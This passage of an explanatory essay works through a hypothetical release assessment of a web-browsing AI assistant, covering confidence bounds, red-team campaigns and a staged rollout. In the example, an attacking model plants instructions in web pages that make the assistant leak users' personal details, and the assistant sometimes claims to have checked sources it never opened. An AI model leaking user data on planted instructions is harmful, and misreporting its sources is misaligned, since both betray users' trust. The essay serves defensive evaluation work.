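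Monitoring a release every day also creates a statistical problem. An ordinary 95% upper bound assumes that the developer fixed the sample size in advance. If they check the bound each morning and expand the release on the first day it looks low enough, they will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes an upper bound on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. This bound stays valid whenever the tester stops. It also works when a session contains several kinds of failure, a case that the Good–Turing estimate doesn't directly cover. The paper applies the bound to testing before deployment, but developers face the same stopping problem during a staged release.

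The bound still assumes that later sessions resemble earlier ones. Enthusiasts, if chosen as the first users, will probably try harder tasks than most people. Attackers may not bother with a feature that reaches 1% of users, since a malicious web page would have few victims. The number of attacks can rise as the feature reaches more users, so seeing few attacks in the first stage is weak evidence that the feature will be secure at full scale.

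### A release assessment for a browsing assistant

Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions without using the internet, and the next version can search the web and open pages. The company is mainly worried about two failures: the assistant might claim to have checked a source it never opened, or it might leak the user's personal details to a website. Suppose also that the graders make no mistakes and the replies are independent.

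The company replays 200,000 random prefixes with simulated web pages. The candidate browses in 10,000 of its replies. The graders find 40 false claims about sources, or 20 per 100,000 replies, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 27. Thirty of the 40 false claims are in browsing replies. They find no leaks, so by the rule of three the upper bound on the leak rate is 1.5 per 100,000 replies. But a leak requires browsing, and for browsing replies the bound is 30 per 100,000. None of the simulated pages contains a malicious instruction.

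Next, the company takes 500 of the browsing prefixes and gives an attacking model up to 20 attempts on each to cause a leak by planting an instruction in a page. The attacking model succeeds on 60 of them. The company then tries the most successful text, unchanged, once on each of 500 other browsing prefixes. The candidate leaks on 25 of them, or 5% of this sample of ordinary browsing.

The company trains the candidate to ignore such instructions and blocks it from opening any address that contains text from the conversation. None of the 60 successful attacks works any more. But when the company replays the 10,000 browsing prefixes again, the candidate fails to open 150 harmless pages, up from 20, because many search addresses contain the user's own words. The company narrows the rule to block only addresses that contain personal details, and the number falls to 25.

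Since the defence has changed, the company attacks it again with three new automated campaigns, each starting from scratch. All three fail. How strongly this suggests that the candidate is safe depends on how often such campaigns succeed against unsafe and safe models. Nine out of ten had succeeded against the unprotected candidate, and one out of ten against an older browsing product that the company considers acceptably safe. If these rates are exact, three failures lower the company's estimate of the probability that the candidate is unsafe from 50% to about 0.1%. But with only ten campaigns against each model, the 95% confidence interval for the 90% success rate goes down to 56%, and the interval for the 10% rate goes up to 45%. With those two values, the estimate falls only to 34%.

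The company now releases the assistant to 1% of its users for two weeks. They receive 300,000 replies, and the assistant browses in 45,000 of them. The graders find 150 false claims about sources, or 50 per 100,000 replies, which is 2.5 times the forecast. Most of the difference arises because the assistant browses in 15% of replies, compared with 5% in the replay. In the replay, false claims occurred in 30 of 10,000 browsing replies and 10 of 190,000 others. With browsing at 15%, those rates would give about 49 per 100,000.

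None of the 45,000 browsing replies contains a leak, which lowers the upper bound on the leak rate from 30 to about 7 per 100,000. About 900 of these replies compare prices for a whole shopping list across several shops, a task that the logs didn't contain. With so few replies, the leak rate on this task could still be as high as 1 in 300.

| Method | What the company can claim | What it can't claim |
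|---|---|---|
| Replay | On last month's requests, about 20 false claims per 100,000 replies and at most 30 leaks per 100,000 browsing replies | The rates when people browse more or meet malicious pages |
| Search for attacks | A planted instruction could cause leaks, and one text worked in about 5% of browsing conversations | How many users would have met such a text |
| Replay after the fix | The narrower rule has little effect on opening harmless pages | That it stops attacks |
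| New campaigns | Three attempts of a stated kind and budget failed against the final defence | That no other attack would work |
| Staged release | About 50 false claims per 100,000 replies among these users in these two weeks, and at most 7 leaks per 100,000 browsing replies | The rates for other users, or once attackers take an interest |

The assistant produced 500,000 replies across the replay and the staged release without an accidental leak. But if it opened three pages in each browsing reply during the staged release, it opened 135,000 pages. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, about eight pages per million, only about one of those pages would have contained a planted instruction.
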